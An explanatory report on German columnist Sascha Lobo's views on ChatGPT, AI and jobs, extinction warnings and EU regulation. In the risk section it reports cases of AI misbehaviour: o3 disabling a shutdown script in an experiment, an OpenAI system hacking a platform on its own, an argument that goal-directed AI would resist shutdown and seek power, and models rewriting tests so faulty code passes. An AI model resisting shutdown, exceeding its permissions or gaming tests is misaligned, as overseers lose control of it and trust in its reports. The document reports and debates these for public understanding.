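# Sascha Lobo on ChatGPT, AI risk and regulation

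## Who is Sascha Lobo, and what did he think of digital technology before ChatGPT?

Sascha Lobo (born 1975) is a German author, podcaster and columnist for the news magazine *Der Spiegel* who writes about how digital technology affects society. He started out in advertising and blogging during the early years of the commercial internet, and his commentary has since widened to politics in general. Artificial intelligence is now one of his main subjects.

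Much of what Sascha Lobo has written about AI concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and its many successors. These are examples of generative AI, software that is trained on large collections of existing material and produces text, images, sound or code on request. ChatGPT uses a large language model, which learns to predict text and which its makers then adjust to answer people. The public debate about such systems soon included existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lobo distrusts the people who warn of extinction. Before he joined that debate, he had been publishing opinions about the internet for more than fifteen years and had changed his mind once, very publicly.

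### Advertising, blogs and a column

In 2000 Lobo founded an advertising agency for web-based firms, which went broke after the dot-com bubble burst. He later worked as a freelance journalist and copywriter, according to a profile by the German broadcaster DW published when he was 37, and helped found the Zentrale Intelligenz Agentur, a network whose members wrote books about the internet. Riesenmaschine ("giant machine"), a group blog, followed in 2005 and won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for web publishing, the next year.

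Also in 2006, he and Holm Friebe published *Wir nennen es Arbeit* ("We call it work"). Its thesis is in the subtitle, which refers to a "digital bohème" and "intelligent life beyond permanent employment". The book presents the internet as a way for people to leave the office and make a living from their own projects without a boss.

Lobo applied the idea to himself in 2007, when he and the blogger Johnny Haeusler co-founded a company, later called adnation, that sold advertising space in blogs. The profile *Sascha Lobo*, published by transmediale, the Berlin festival for digital culture, describes him as a controversial figure among bloggers, some of whom took his open pursuit of money from blogging as a provocation. According to the profile, the quarrel also exposed that bloggers had no settled code of ethics of the kind journalists have.

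Lobo's column for *Der Spiegel*'s website began in January 2011 under the title "Mensch-Maschine" ("man-machine"), according to meet-live's speaker page *Sascha Lobo*. He wrote only about digital topics at first and later about "many big and small contemporary issues", according to IBA's *Wherever Whenever*, the 2024 programme of a festival on work culture. The programme describes the column as weekly and still running. It is less clear whether the column still appears in late 2026. *Keynote Speaker*, from the speaker agency Premium Speakers, also uses the present tense, but agencies don't update such texts quickly.

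The column is only part of his work. He has advised the Social Democratic Party on its online work. re:publica (2022), the Berlin conference on internet and society, billed his regular keynote as a "virtually traditional State of the Union address" and also listed a live episode of "Feel the News", the podcast on the week's biggest debate that he hosts with Jule Lobo. The short notice *Podcast Tip* describes an earlier podcast, "Zukunft verstehen" ("Understanding the future"), as a joint venture with the network equipment maker Cisco. In September 2023 he joined the advisory board of IU Internationale Hochschule, a private German university. Freelance Unlocked's *Sascha Lobo* lists him as a "podcaster and digital entrepreneur", and WinFuture's *Schwache KI-Strategie* (2026), a news report of 1 November, calls him a "digital expert".

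Companies also pay him to explain technology to them. Premium Speakers lists Volkswagen, the trade fair organiser Deutsche Messe and the Fraunhofer research institutes among his consulting clients, and meet-live adds lectures for Siemens and Lufthansa. He therefore earns money by telling German businesses to take digital change seriously, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

### "The internet is broken"

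Lobo's writing before 2013 was less enthusiastic about the internet than his later repentance might suggest. In 2012 he and the writer Kathrin Passig published *Internet – Segen oder Fluch* ("Internet: blessing or curse"). The reviewer for the culture blog Revierpassagen (2012) noted that the pair deliberately took no position. They set out to explain how each side sees the matter, and closed every chapter with a "collection of not so good arguments". The reviewer found the prose dry in places and the introduction long-winded, but recommended the book both to people too uncritical of the internet and to people too critical of it.

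In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. They showed that the agency and its partners were collecting internet and telephone data on an enormous scale, partly through a programme called Prism that drew on the large American internet companies. This was awkward for someone with Lobo's history, because the services that let a freelancer work from anywhere also let an intelligence agency watch their users.

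He wrote about the affair in "The year the internet grew up", an essay published under the heading "Continuing catastrophe" in iRights' yearbook of German internet politics, *das netz 2013/2014*. In January 2014, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* published the essay that people still associate with him, known by the phrase "Das Internet ist kaputt" ("The internet is broken"). Another phrase from that period, "Ich spüre eine Kränkung", is harder to translate. A *Kränkung* is an insult that wounds one's pride, and Sigmund Freud used the word for the blows that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had dealt to human self-regard. Lobo had a political grievance, but he was also hurt that he had been wrong about something he cared about.

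In *Wo bist du, Netzgemeinde?*, a report for the weekly *Jungle World*, Federica Matteoni (2014) described this phase as Lobo's mourning after a separation from his utopia.

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, replied to Lobo in the same newspaper. Morozov had never shared Lobo's utopian view of the internet. His book *The Net Delusion* (2011) attacked the belief that the internet favours democracy over dictatorship, and *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) criticised the habit of treating "the internet" as a single thing with a nature of its own. The second book's argument also counts against the sentence "the internet is broken", even as a confession. Cables and protocols worked the same way in 2013 as in 2012. The problems lay with governments, secret services, companies and the laws that bind them or fail to, and disappointment with a technology does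 little to show what should change in any of those.

By May 2014 Lobo had himself shifted the blame from the technology to people. In a speech at that year's re:publica, he told the audience "Ihr habt versagt" ("You have failed"). He meant the *Netzgemeinde*, the "net community" of Germans who care about a free internet. Matteoni, who heard the speech, wrote that Lobo was angry, or at least took pains to look it. She also noticed that hardly anyone at the conference would admit to belonging to the Netzgemeinde, so it was unclear whom he was accusing. Still, the speech improved on calling the technology "broken", because people could put their own failure right.

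### Platform capitalism

Lobo was disillusioned by the economics of digital technology as well as by surveillance. He helped to popularise the term "platform capitalism", which he used in 2014 for an economy in which a few companies own the digital marketplaces that others must use, and set their terms. He was criticising the friendlier label "sharing economy", then the usual name for services through which private individuals rent out rooms or drive strangers around. The theorist Sebastian Olma took up the idea in English, and P2P Foundation's *Going beyond platform capitalism* reprints part of his discussion.

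The extract opens with a passage that is probably Lobo's own, in translation. It argues that whoever runs a platform controls how buyers and sellers meet, and can therefore turn every transaction into an auction. "Nothing minimizes cost better than an auction", it continues, and that includes the cost of labour. On a platform, for example, a translator who used to agree a fee with a regular client bids against everyone who has signed up, including people who translate in the evenings and don't need the fee to live on. Even if these amateurs win little work, their presence lowers the price, creating what the passage calls a "dumping market".

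It does not treat this outcome as fixed. Platforms also bring "enormous advantages", and society has to decide which of the two it gets.

The word "auction" is slightly too strong, because Uber, the best-known platform of those years, generally set fares itself and its drivers did not underbid one another. But a company can push pay down without formal bidding if it can admit new sellers at will and change the terms overnight. Lobo's view had changed a great deal since *Wir nennen es Arbeit*. In 2006 his hero was the freelancer without a boss, but eight years later he saw that same freelancer as the most exposed, because platforms now controlled the work as a boss would, without taking on an employer's duties.

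He also worried about Europe's position. An interview with him by save.ch, from the years when his column was still labelled "S.P.O.N.", is headlined "I don't think a Silicon Valley would be possible in Europe". In it he rejected the idea that digital society is a separate area for specialists, calling it "the only society that's going to exist in the future".

### *Realitätsschock* and the years before ChatGPT

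Lobo's 2019 book *Realitätsschock* ("Reality shock"), subtitled "Ten lessons from the present", spends its first 180 pages on the climate, migration, integration and the political turn to the right, and then comes to China. The climate chapter is about "how we suddenly notice that our way of life has consequences". The facts had been there for decades, and the shock comes from suddenly noticing them. Technology runs through the book's other subjects rather than being its main topic. Lobo describes migration today as "a highly digital phenomenon", for instance, and in the China chapter he writes of a "world machine". A 2020 paperback added a chapter on the coronavirus.

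The same idea appears in his work as a speaker. *Sascha Lobo*, a text Katharina Schlangenotto (2021) wrote for his agency, presents him as someone who explains why changes that used to take years now happen "at lightning speed", and why people have to keep up. That text is marketing, and few companies would object to a paid speaker telling them that everything is getting faster. The idea matters more in *Realitätsschock*, because a society that notices its problems late will also act on them late. *Die große Vertrauenskrise* (2023) extended his interest in shaken societies to the loss of trust.

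Lobo may have thought less about AI before ChatGPT than his publicity implies. According to the IBA programme, he has lectured on "digitisation and artificial intelligence" since 2006, but digitisation was plainly the larger subject in a career built on blogs, advertising and social media. The meet-live page lists AI, Bitcoin and blockchain together as one lecture topic, while Premium Speakers now advertises a whole talk on Europe's "AI Challenge".

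## What does he expect ChatGPT and similar systems to do to work and public debate?

Lobo expects generative AI to change work about as deeply as industrialisation did, and he thinks most areas of life will gain from it. He has also said that unemployment in Germany could reach 30% if the country fails to make the change.

He was more hopeful in 2023, when he gave the keynote at a Munich conference held by bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, and urged Europe not to be paralysed by AI. In *We need something like the economic miracle in the AI sector*, an interview from the same event, bidt asked him which areas of life AI would improve over the next 10 to 15 years, and he said most of them. That is hard to check before the mid-2030s and may be hard to check even then, since almost every area of life will see some benefit from a widely used technology.

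Lobo made the comparison with industrialisation in a January interview with KUKA (2025), a maker of industrial robots. He said many others shared this view, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang sells the chips that most AI runs on and KUKA sells automation, so neither had much reason to play down the comparison. Lobo called the coming period an age of "efficiency radicalism", in which every transformation aims at a drastic gain in efficiency.

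Industrialisation is a less comforting precedent for AI than it may sound. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but many who lived through the change died before then. If AI follows that pattern, a whole generation of workers could lose out even if Lobo is right about the long-run benefits.

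He advised KUKA's readers to start early. He said people should teach themselves how AI works, and Germans should drop their perfectionism, try things out and learn to "fail forward". Companies and employees should find out together how AI changes their work. German law already provides some structure for this. Works councils, which staff elect to represent them, have a say when employers introduce certain technical systems and can call in an expert to assess AI. But the advice also depends on trust, the subject of his book *Die große Vertrauenskrise*. Employees know best which of their tasks a machine could take over, but they have little reason to tell an employer who might use the answer to cut their jobs or pay.

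### The 30% forecast

In autumn 2026, Lobo discussed unemployment on the journalist Paul Ronzheimer's podcast. According to WinFuture's summary, he considers a rate of up to 30% possible if the technological transformation fails, and thinks the risk grows the less Germany uses AI sensibly. He expects well-paid jobs to become rarer, but doesn't expect a general wave of layoffs.

It is hard to see how unemployment could reach 30% without mass layoffs, so the claims most likely describe two different futures. In the one Lobo expects, German companies adopt AI and keep most of their staff, but fewer of the jobs pay well. In the one he fears, they adopt it badly or not at all, while companies in America and China do adopt it. A German machine builder then loses orders to a competitor that designs and quotes faster, and eventually it shrinks or closes. Its workers lose their jobs because of AI,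 even though AI never took over their tasks. This also explains why he thinks using less AI makes unemployment more likely, which is the reverse of the usual fear.

Unemployment of 30% would mean roughly 14 million people out of work in Germany, which has a labour force of some 46 million. In 2025, about three million were registered as unemployed, a little over 6%. The highest annual average rate since reunification was just under 12%, in 2005, and Germany last saw anything like 30% in 1932.

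East Germany after 1990 is probably the closest modern case of the failure Lobo describes. Its factories suddenly had to compete with western companies that had better equipment, and whole industries collapsed. Unemployment approached 20% at its worst, and would have been higher without early retirement, job schemes and the departure of many younger people to the west. Falling behind competitors can therefore cause mass unemployment, but even this sudden collapse left the official rate well below 30%. A country that adopts AI too slowly has more time to react. Much of its work, such as in hospitals, schools and restaurants, also faces no foreign competition, although those employers suffer too once their customers and taxpayers have less money.

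Reaching 30% would therefore take a very severe failure. The words "up to" and "possible" make Lobo's claim hard to disprove, and WinFuture reports neither a date nor a probability. The figure is more useful as a warning about the direction of the risk than as a testable forecast.

### Fewer well-paid jobs

The milder prediction is the more useful one, and others share it. Teles (2026) made a similar case in *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne* ("AI isn't taking our jobs, it's taking our wages"), published in September 2026 in the German edition of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Teles argued that AI will probably create more jobs than it destroys in the short run, but that bosses will use it to devalue work and push down pay. For example, if software writes the first draft of a translation and the translator only corrects it, the client pays less per page and can choose among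 more people, because correcting a decent draft takes less skill than translating from nothing. The translator still has work, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. Lobo had made a similar argument about online platforms in 2014.

The European Central Bank's chief economist has also warned that AI weakens employees and lets salaries stagnate, according to a headline in WinFuture.

Lobo and Teles disagree about the remedy. Lobo wants German companies to use more AI and use it better, while Teles wants workers to treat its introduction as a class struggle and fight for public control. Lobo's argument has a gap, because faster adoption might well prevent the collapse he fears but would not by itself keep jobs well paid. If Teles is right about how employers will use the technology, it could lower pay. Cooperation between companies and staff would help only where staff have enough bargaining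 power to claim part of the gain.

### What the labour market shows so far

German labour-market research gives some support to Lobo's view that there will be no general wave of layoffs. Enzo Weber of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, accepts in the Deutschlandfunk radio interview *KI ersetzt Jobs* (2026) that AI replaces jobs. But he sees this as a chance for innovation, provided people take on tasks that previously lacked resources. For instance, if software checks a building authority's routine applications, its staff could inspect sites they never had time to visit.

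The IAB and two partner institutes had simulated a future of this kind in 2025. In the simulation, wider use of AI added about 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth over fifteen years. Total employment stayed roughly the same, while about 1.6 million jobs either disappeared or were created. This is close to the future Lobo expects, at least in the number of jobs. The simulation can't test the future he fears, because it assumes that Germany does adopt AI.

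Company announcements have been a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Reinboth (2026), in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job* ("AI won't steal your job for now"), notes that the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that AI would handle two out of three customer service tasks and replace 700 positions. Klarna is now hiring customer service staff again. The carmaker Ford has also had to hire quality control staff again, and IBM is creating entry-level jobs of a kind it had cut. These reversals are evidence against a sudden wave of layoffs, but they are less informative about the coming years, because Klarna based its announcement on chatbots far weaker than those of late 2026.

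History supports Weber's view. People have feared for centuries that machines would make them superfluous, but as Deutschlandfunk's *Angst vor der Job-Apokalypse* (2026) notes, things have always turned out differently so far.

Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* ("The work that isn't coming back"), explains why that record might not hold. The essay starts with Factory 56, a Mercedes-Benz plant that opened in 2020. The company reported 25% higher efficiency than in its previous assembly of the same model, and announced more than 1,500 jobs in the new hall. Fersen writes that Germans like to reassure themselves with such pictures of an automated factory full of people, but that this reassurance has always depended on new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Automation pushes people out of old tasks, and the new ones bring them back in. Once machines also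 do the new tasks more cheaply, those tasks no longer bring people back.

This is a more serious challenge to Lobo than the optimists' case. His advice assumes that a country which uses AI sensibly keeps its people in work. If Fersen is right, sensible use only delays the problem, and the countries that adopt AI fastest may reach it first. People might still find work in such an economy, because computing power and robots cost money and nobody will use them for everything. But no employer would pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages would fall as machines get cheaper. Lobo's prediction about well-paid jobs would then come true even if Germany had followed all his advice.

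### A debate about the wrong things

Lobo also complained to Ronzheimer about how Germans discuss technology. He said AI has been a compulsory subject in Chinese high schools since 2018, while Germany is still debating basic questions of media use. He joked that Germans would rather argue about whether children under 27 should be allowed near a smartphone.

The claim about China is too strong. National standards published in early 2018 brought AI into the high school course on information technology, but the separate introductory module on AI was one of several that pupils could choose. Beijing made AI lessons compulsory in its schools only in autumn 2025, with a minimum of eight hours a year. China still moved early, so the comparison is somewhat embarrassing for Germany. The criticism of the smartphone debate is weaker, because a school can ban phones in the playground and still teach how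 a language model works.

His own forecast hasn't calmed the debate much. In Munich he talked about how to reduce people's fear of AI. Three years later, WinFuture ran its report on the podcast under a headline about job losses and opened with a "bleak forecast for the labour market". The article gives the condition attached to the 30% and says he expects no general layoffs, but neither point is in the headline.

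## Does he think AI could end humanity, and why does he distrust those who say so?

Lobo doesn't expect AI to kill everyone by 2030. He worries more about criminals and hostile governments getting hold of powerful AI. He doesn't seem to have called extinction impossible or given it a probability. Many of his comments are about the people who warn of extinction, because he thinks their warnings suit the AI companies.

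### Two appeals in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its pause letter in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to develop safety protocols. They wanted governments to step in if the labs refused. The labs did not pause. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, along with more than 15,000 others by that summer, according to Horizons (2023), a journal of international affairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years, thought the letter too timid and wanted a complete worldwide moratorium.

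The extinction statement followed in May, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Its single sentence calls on the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it. Among them were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bill Gates, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which today's AI runs.

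Suspicion about company motives fits the statement much better than the letter. A six-month halt would have cost OpenAI money and might have ended its lead, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the letter. He did sign the statement, which committed him to very little, since it contains no deadline or rule. Musk, however, signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which could have used a pause to catch up.

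### "Useful idiots"

For Lobo's argument from this period, this report relies only on a second-hand summary. Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology, gave it in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), a March 2024 interview for the journal *TATuP*. According to Heil, Lobo warns that AI companies have every interest in people focusing on speculative future risks, because this distracts from present ones.

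The reasoning behind this is probably that politicians and journalists can only deal with so many problems at once. Some harms from AI already have victims, such as a person about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record. Putting these harms right costs the companies money, and so would any serious attempt to limit OpenAI's market power. A superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has no victims who could sue. If a parliament spends its hearings on extinction, it has less time for the existing harms.

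People might discount such a warning from Altman alone, but they are more likely to believe a famous scientist. This is presumably why Lobo called sincere signatories "nützliche Idioten" (useful idiots). The phrase became common in the Cold War for Westerners who served Soviet aims in good faith. By using it, Lobo insults these people but accepts that they mean what they say, so he doesn't have to show that Hinton or Bengio is after money.

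Altman's behaviour gave Lobo some support. In May 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, though he took this back within days. This is much how a company would have acted if it wanted rules for future systems and as few as possible for its current products.

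Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other AI risks. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, not how parliaments spend their time, so Lobo could still be right about politics. But his argument needs evidence that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, and the best evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

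### Karl von Wendt's reply

Heil put Lobo's objection to Karl von Wendt, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels about dangerous AI under the name Karl Olsberg. Von Wendt partly shares the suspicion and understands why people distrust Musk and Altman. In his view, the two may be speaking out of business calculation or self-importance, and they are doing everything to bring the danger about.

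But he pointed out that they are far from the only ones. Bengio and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Russell had been warning about uncontrollable AI for years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for work on human judgement, signed a similar appeal shortly before an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Von Wendt found it "rather arrogant and presumptuous" to call such people useful idiots. He would prefer the public debate to set motives aside and address the arguments for and against the risk.

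Von Wendt's own argument begins with the problem of hiring someone to do a job. When you have a house built, it's hard to explain exactly what you want, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and some defects only show years later. He thinks all of this is worse with AI, because we understand it less well than we understand people and can't take it to court.

He then asks what an AI would do if it had a goal and could make plans that took its own existence into account. It can't reach that goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. So whatever the goal is, the AI has a reason to prevent both, and usually also a reason to gain power and influence. It would have these reasons even if it didn't fear death or hate people. An AI told to cure a disease would have the same reason to stay switched on as one told to make paper clips.

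This explains why an AI might resist, but doesn't show that it could succeed. A system that works on a short task and then stops also has little reason to resist, and developers can try to train AI to accept correction. Von Wendt himself said in 2024 that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were not yet agents of this kind, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically.

An experiment has since provided some evidence for what von Wendt described, though it is a small example. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 to permit a shutdown while it was working through maths problems. In 7 of 100 runs the model disabled the shutdown script anyway. The most likely explanation is that its training had rewarded it for getting past obstacles, which is very different from planning to survive.

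His remedy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he is useful to the AI industry. He wants developers to give up general-purpose AI, the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, at least until they know how to control it. He wants the money to go into specialised systems instead, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Von Wendt wanted society to prepare even if his timeline was wrong, so that it would avoid another nasty surprise like Covid-19 or climate change. Lobo had made a similar complaint about the climate in *Realitätsschock*. But climate scientists had measurements, while the case for runaway AI in 2024 was mostly theoretical.

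### Three questions

By autumn 2026 the warnings had become more frequent and more specific. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Lobo disagreed in *Sascha Lobo über Gefahr durch KI*, an interview published on 7 October (Kugler, 2026). He called the discussion "overheated" and said he recognised a pattern from earlier arguments about video games and social media, in which people talk a lot about dangers and stop distinguishing between very different things.

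He said the debate was mixing up several questions:

- Does AI start to act on its own?
- Does AI threaten the survival of humanity?
- Can malicious people misuse AI?

This is the most useful thing he has said on the subject, because the answers can differ. An AI agent could break into a company's computers without being told to and do only modest damage, while a terrorist group could use an obedient AI to design a virus that kills millions. Someone who reads about the first case learns little about the risk of extinction.

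Lobo himself thinks misuse is the greatest danger. In Unternehmen-Heute's news agency summary, *Lobo hält Deutschland nur zum Teil für gewappnet gegen KI-Hacks*, he says Vladimir Putin, North Korea and Iran will probably use AI more and more for their own ends. Criminals already use it, he says, and new points of attack are appearing everywhere, from government agencies to small online shops. He thinks Germany is only partly prepared. Work to protect the state and its institutions has begun, but it needs time, money and skilled people, who are scarce.

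This view has the advantage of requiring no theory about what an AI might want. Hostile governments and criminals were already attacking hospitals and power grids before ChatGPT. His remedy is also sensible whichever danger turns out to be larger, since a well-protected power grid is harder to break into, both for a Russian hacker and for an AI agent acting without human instruction.

But by the time Lobo asked whether AI acts on its own, the question was no longer hypothetical. *Horror-Szenarien sind gut für die Branche* ("Horror scenarios are good for the industry"; Bergt, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI system launched a cyberattack and hacked a software platform. The incident is weak evidence that AI could end humanity, but it makes it harder to treat misuse as the whole problem, because keeping AI away from bad people doesn't help if the system attacks without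 them.

The comparison with video games and social media is less convincing than the three questions. Fears about violent games mostly came to little, but it is harder to say that of social media. An overheated debate can still be about a real danger. Some people suspected mass surveillance of the internet long before Snowden's documents proved it. Their warning deserved more attention than it got, and Lobo was hurt to find how wrong he had been.

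### Bill Gates on television

Two weeks after the interview, Lobo appeared on "Markus Lanz", a talk show on the public broadcaster ZDF, with the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and Christoph Schell, the head of KUKA (ZDF, *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026*, 2026). The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could set off events in which up to a billion people die. Lobo said he had barely managed to suppress his gag reflex, according to Ewald's review of the programme, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen* (2026). Lanz said the warning infuriated him too.

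Lobo returned to Gates on Paul Ronzheimer's podcast, where he and Ronzheimer discussed possible economic interests behind warnings from AI pioneers like Gates. WinFuture mentions this only in passing and doesn't report which interests Lobo had in mind. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI is an obvious candidate.

Even so, Gates is an awkward target for Lobo. WinFuture's *Bill Gates warnt vor KI-Gefahr* (2026) reports that in an essay that August, Gates had warned of mass unemployment, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and called on politicians to act. Cyberattacks and bioterrorism are forms of misuse, which Lobo himself ranks as the greatest danger. A billion deaths, about an eighth of the world's population, would be a catastrophe but not extinction. If Gates was thinking of an engineered disease, he and Lobo disagree mainly about the size of the danger.

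Gates also accused the technology industry of playing the risks down. Lobo's 2023 argument suggests the industry would do the opposite, though people within it disagree. Yann LeCun dismissed the fear of uncontrollable AI as wild speculation while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which competes with OpenAI. He had a commercial interest too, because a company that wants to release powerful models freely has good reason to call them harmless. Anyone who ignores Altman because of his job has the same reason to be wary of LeCun.

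### What a motive can show

Many in the German press share Lobo's scepticism. The journalist Eva Wolfangel complains in Übermedien's *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026) ("Of course we can stop it"), a podcast on media criticism, that journalists keep spreading the AI companies' narratives. In *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ("Yes, AI will kill us all, but not in the way you think"), Sander (2026) calls the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous and the real threat much more immediate. Lagozinski (2026) reports in *Entschleunigung mit Hintergedanken* ("Slowing down with ulterior motives") that when several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, experts suspected that altruism had little to do with it.

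Skeptics are right to ask who benefits from these warnings. A leading AI company may welcome a general slowdown because it keeps rivals behind and saves money on computing. Warning that a product could end the world is also good advertising if customers take the danger as a sign that the product can do their work. The warning would be more convincing if the company accepted a binding halt that outsiders could check and that covered its own next model.

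But a motive affects only how much weight a warning deserves. A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe learns nothing from an executive who would give the same warning whether or not it was true. The reader should stay at 5% rather than drop to zero, because a self-interested warning isn't evidence of safety. If the warning comes from someone who would be four times as likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't, the reader should go up to about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether the people who give warnings have something to sell.

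Many of the people who warn about AI don't gain from doing so, or are acting against their interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, says in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It's time to get rid of the CEO", 2026) that companies on the way to superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Few companies would pay for a campaign to hold them to a standard that nobody yet knows how to meet.

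The sceptics have interests too. Lobo gives paid talks to companies that want to use AI, and he might get fewer bookings if he told them it would soon kill everyone. Von Wendt sells novels about the danger, but neither man's business interests show whether an AI would resist being switched off.

Lobo's dismissal of people like Hinton as "useful idiots" only works if they are wrong. If the danger is real, a scientist who warns of it is doing the public a service, even if Altman also benefits. Lobo therefore needs a separate reason to think the scientists are mistaken. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, offers one in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) ("Are we at the mercy of the machines?"). She says we tend to credit computer scientists who work closely on language models with extraordinary competence and immense knowledge, and she includes Hinton's warnings in this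 criticism. Someone can understand how a neural network learns and still be a poor judge of how it will affect the world. This is a fairer objection than Lobo's, although it also gives us less reason to trust experts who say there is nothing to fear.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano is harder for Lobo to dismiss than Gates or Altman. He helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, the method that turned language models into usable chatbots. He left OpenAI in 2021, founded a non-profit research group and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

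Lobo made his comments before this speech, and his 2023 argument doesn't apply well to it. He objected to speculation about a future so distant that it drew attention away from the present. Christiano is talking about the years through 2029, and his concern is based on how companies train AI now. Training rewards a model for a high score, which isn't the same as helping the user, and Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading. For example, a programming assistant might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes.

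That is already a problem for anyone who pays for the code. A regulator who took Christiano seriously would have to look closely at the products AI companies sell today, which is what Lobo accused the companies of trying to avoid. A takeover is still far beyond rewriting a test, and three years is a very short time to get there. Lobo can reasonably doubt that part of the forecast, but he would need technical grounds.

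## What does he want Europe to do about AI rules and AI companies?

Lobo wants Europe to regulate AI less, invest in it more and teach far more people to use it. He also distrusts the American companies that sell most of it. These positions are compatible if Europe relaxes the rules that burden small companies and keeps those that restrain large ones, but he didn't make that distinction in his complaints in autumn 2026.

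### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. On 2 August, the German blog Basic Thinking (2024) complained that much remained unclear.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid counts as high-risk, so its maker must test it, document it, build in logging and make sure a person can step in. Chatbots must tell people that they are machines, and deepfakes need a label. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, carry no new duties.

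General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applications. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no separate rules for them. Lawmakers added some after ChatGPT appeared. The makers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. Its maker must also look for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

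Germany tried to replace most of these duties with self-regulation. In November 2023 it agreed with France and Italy that the makers should have to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of what their models can and can't do, at first without penalties. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself. They also had companies to protect, notably Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. According to Schwartmann and Köhler's *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*, the legal duties survived a negotiation in early December that lasted almost three days. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), fears that the three governments might block the law lasted until their representatives accepted the final text on 2 February 2024.

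In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Gstrein, in *The EU AI Act*, accused it of a lack of vision that threatens constitutional control of AI. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates in May 2026. On that timetable, this is how things stand in December 2026:

- The bans have applied since February 2025.
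- The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026.
- The duties to identify chatbots and label deepfakes have applied since August 2026.
- The high-risk rules start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

The part of the Act that would be most expensive for most young companies therefore did not yet apply when Lobo complained about overregulation. These companies may already be paying lawyers to prepare for it, but nobody can yet measure its effect on them.

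### From a lost story to deliberate obstacles

Lobo's criticism of regulation has become harsher since 2023, but is otherwise similar. At the Munich conference that year, bidt asked him how Germans could lose their fear of AI. He said they needed a positive story of progress, like the one they had in the 1950s and early 1960s, and that Germany had lost it "somewhere between data protection and 'diesel engines are cool'". He treated data protection as one symptom of a national mood. He wanted the new story to come "from below" rather than from politicians or corporations, and thought a company founder, some students or a single inventive researcher could start it.

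He is more direct about the law in *Lobo*, an undated notice from the consulting firm PwC. He says that AI will transform the economy as the steam engine did, and that Germany and Europe will lose jobs and prosperity if they constrain AI too tightly.

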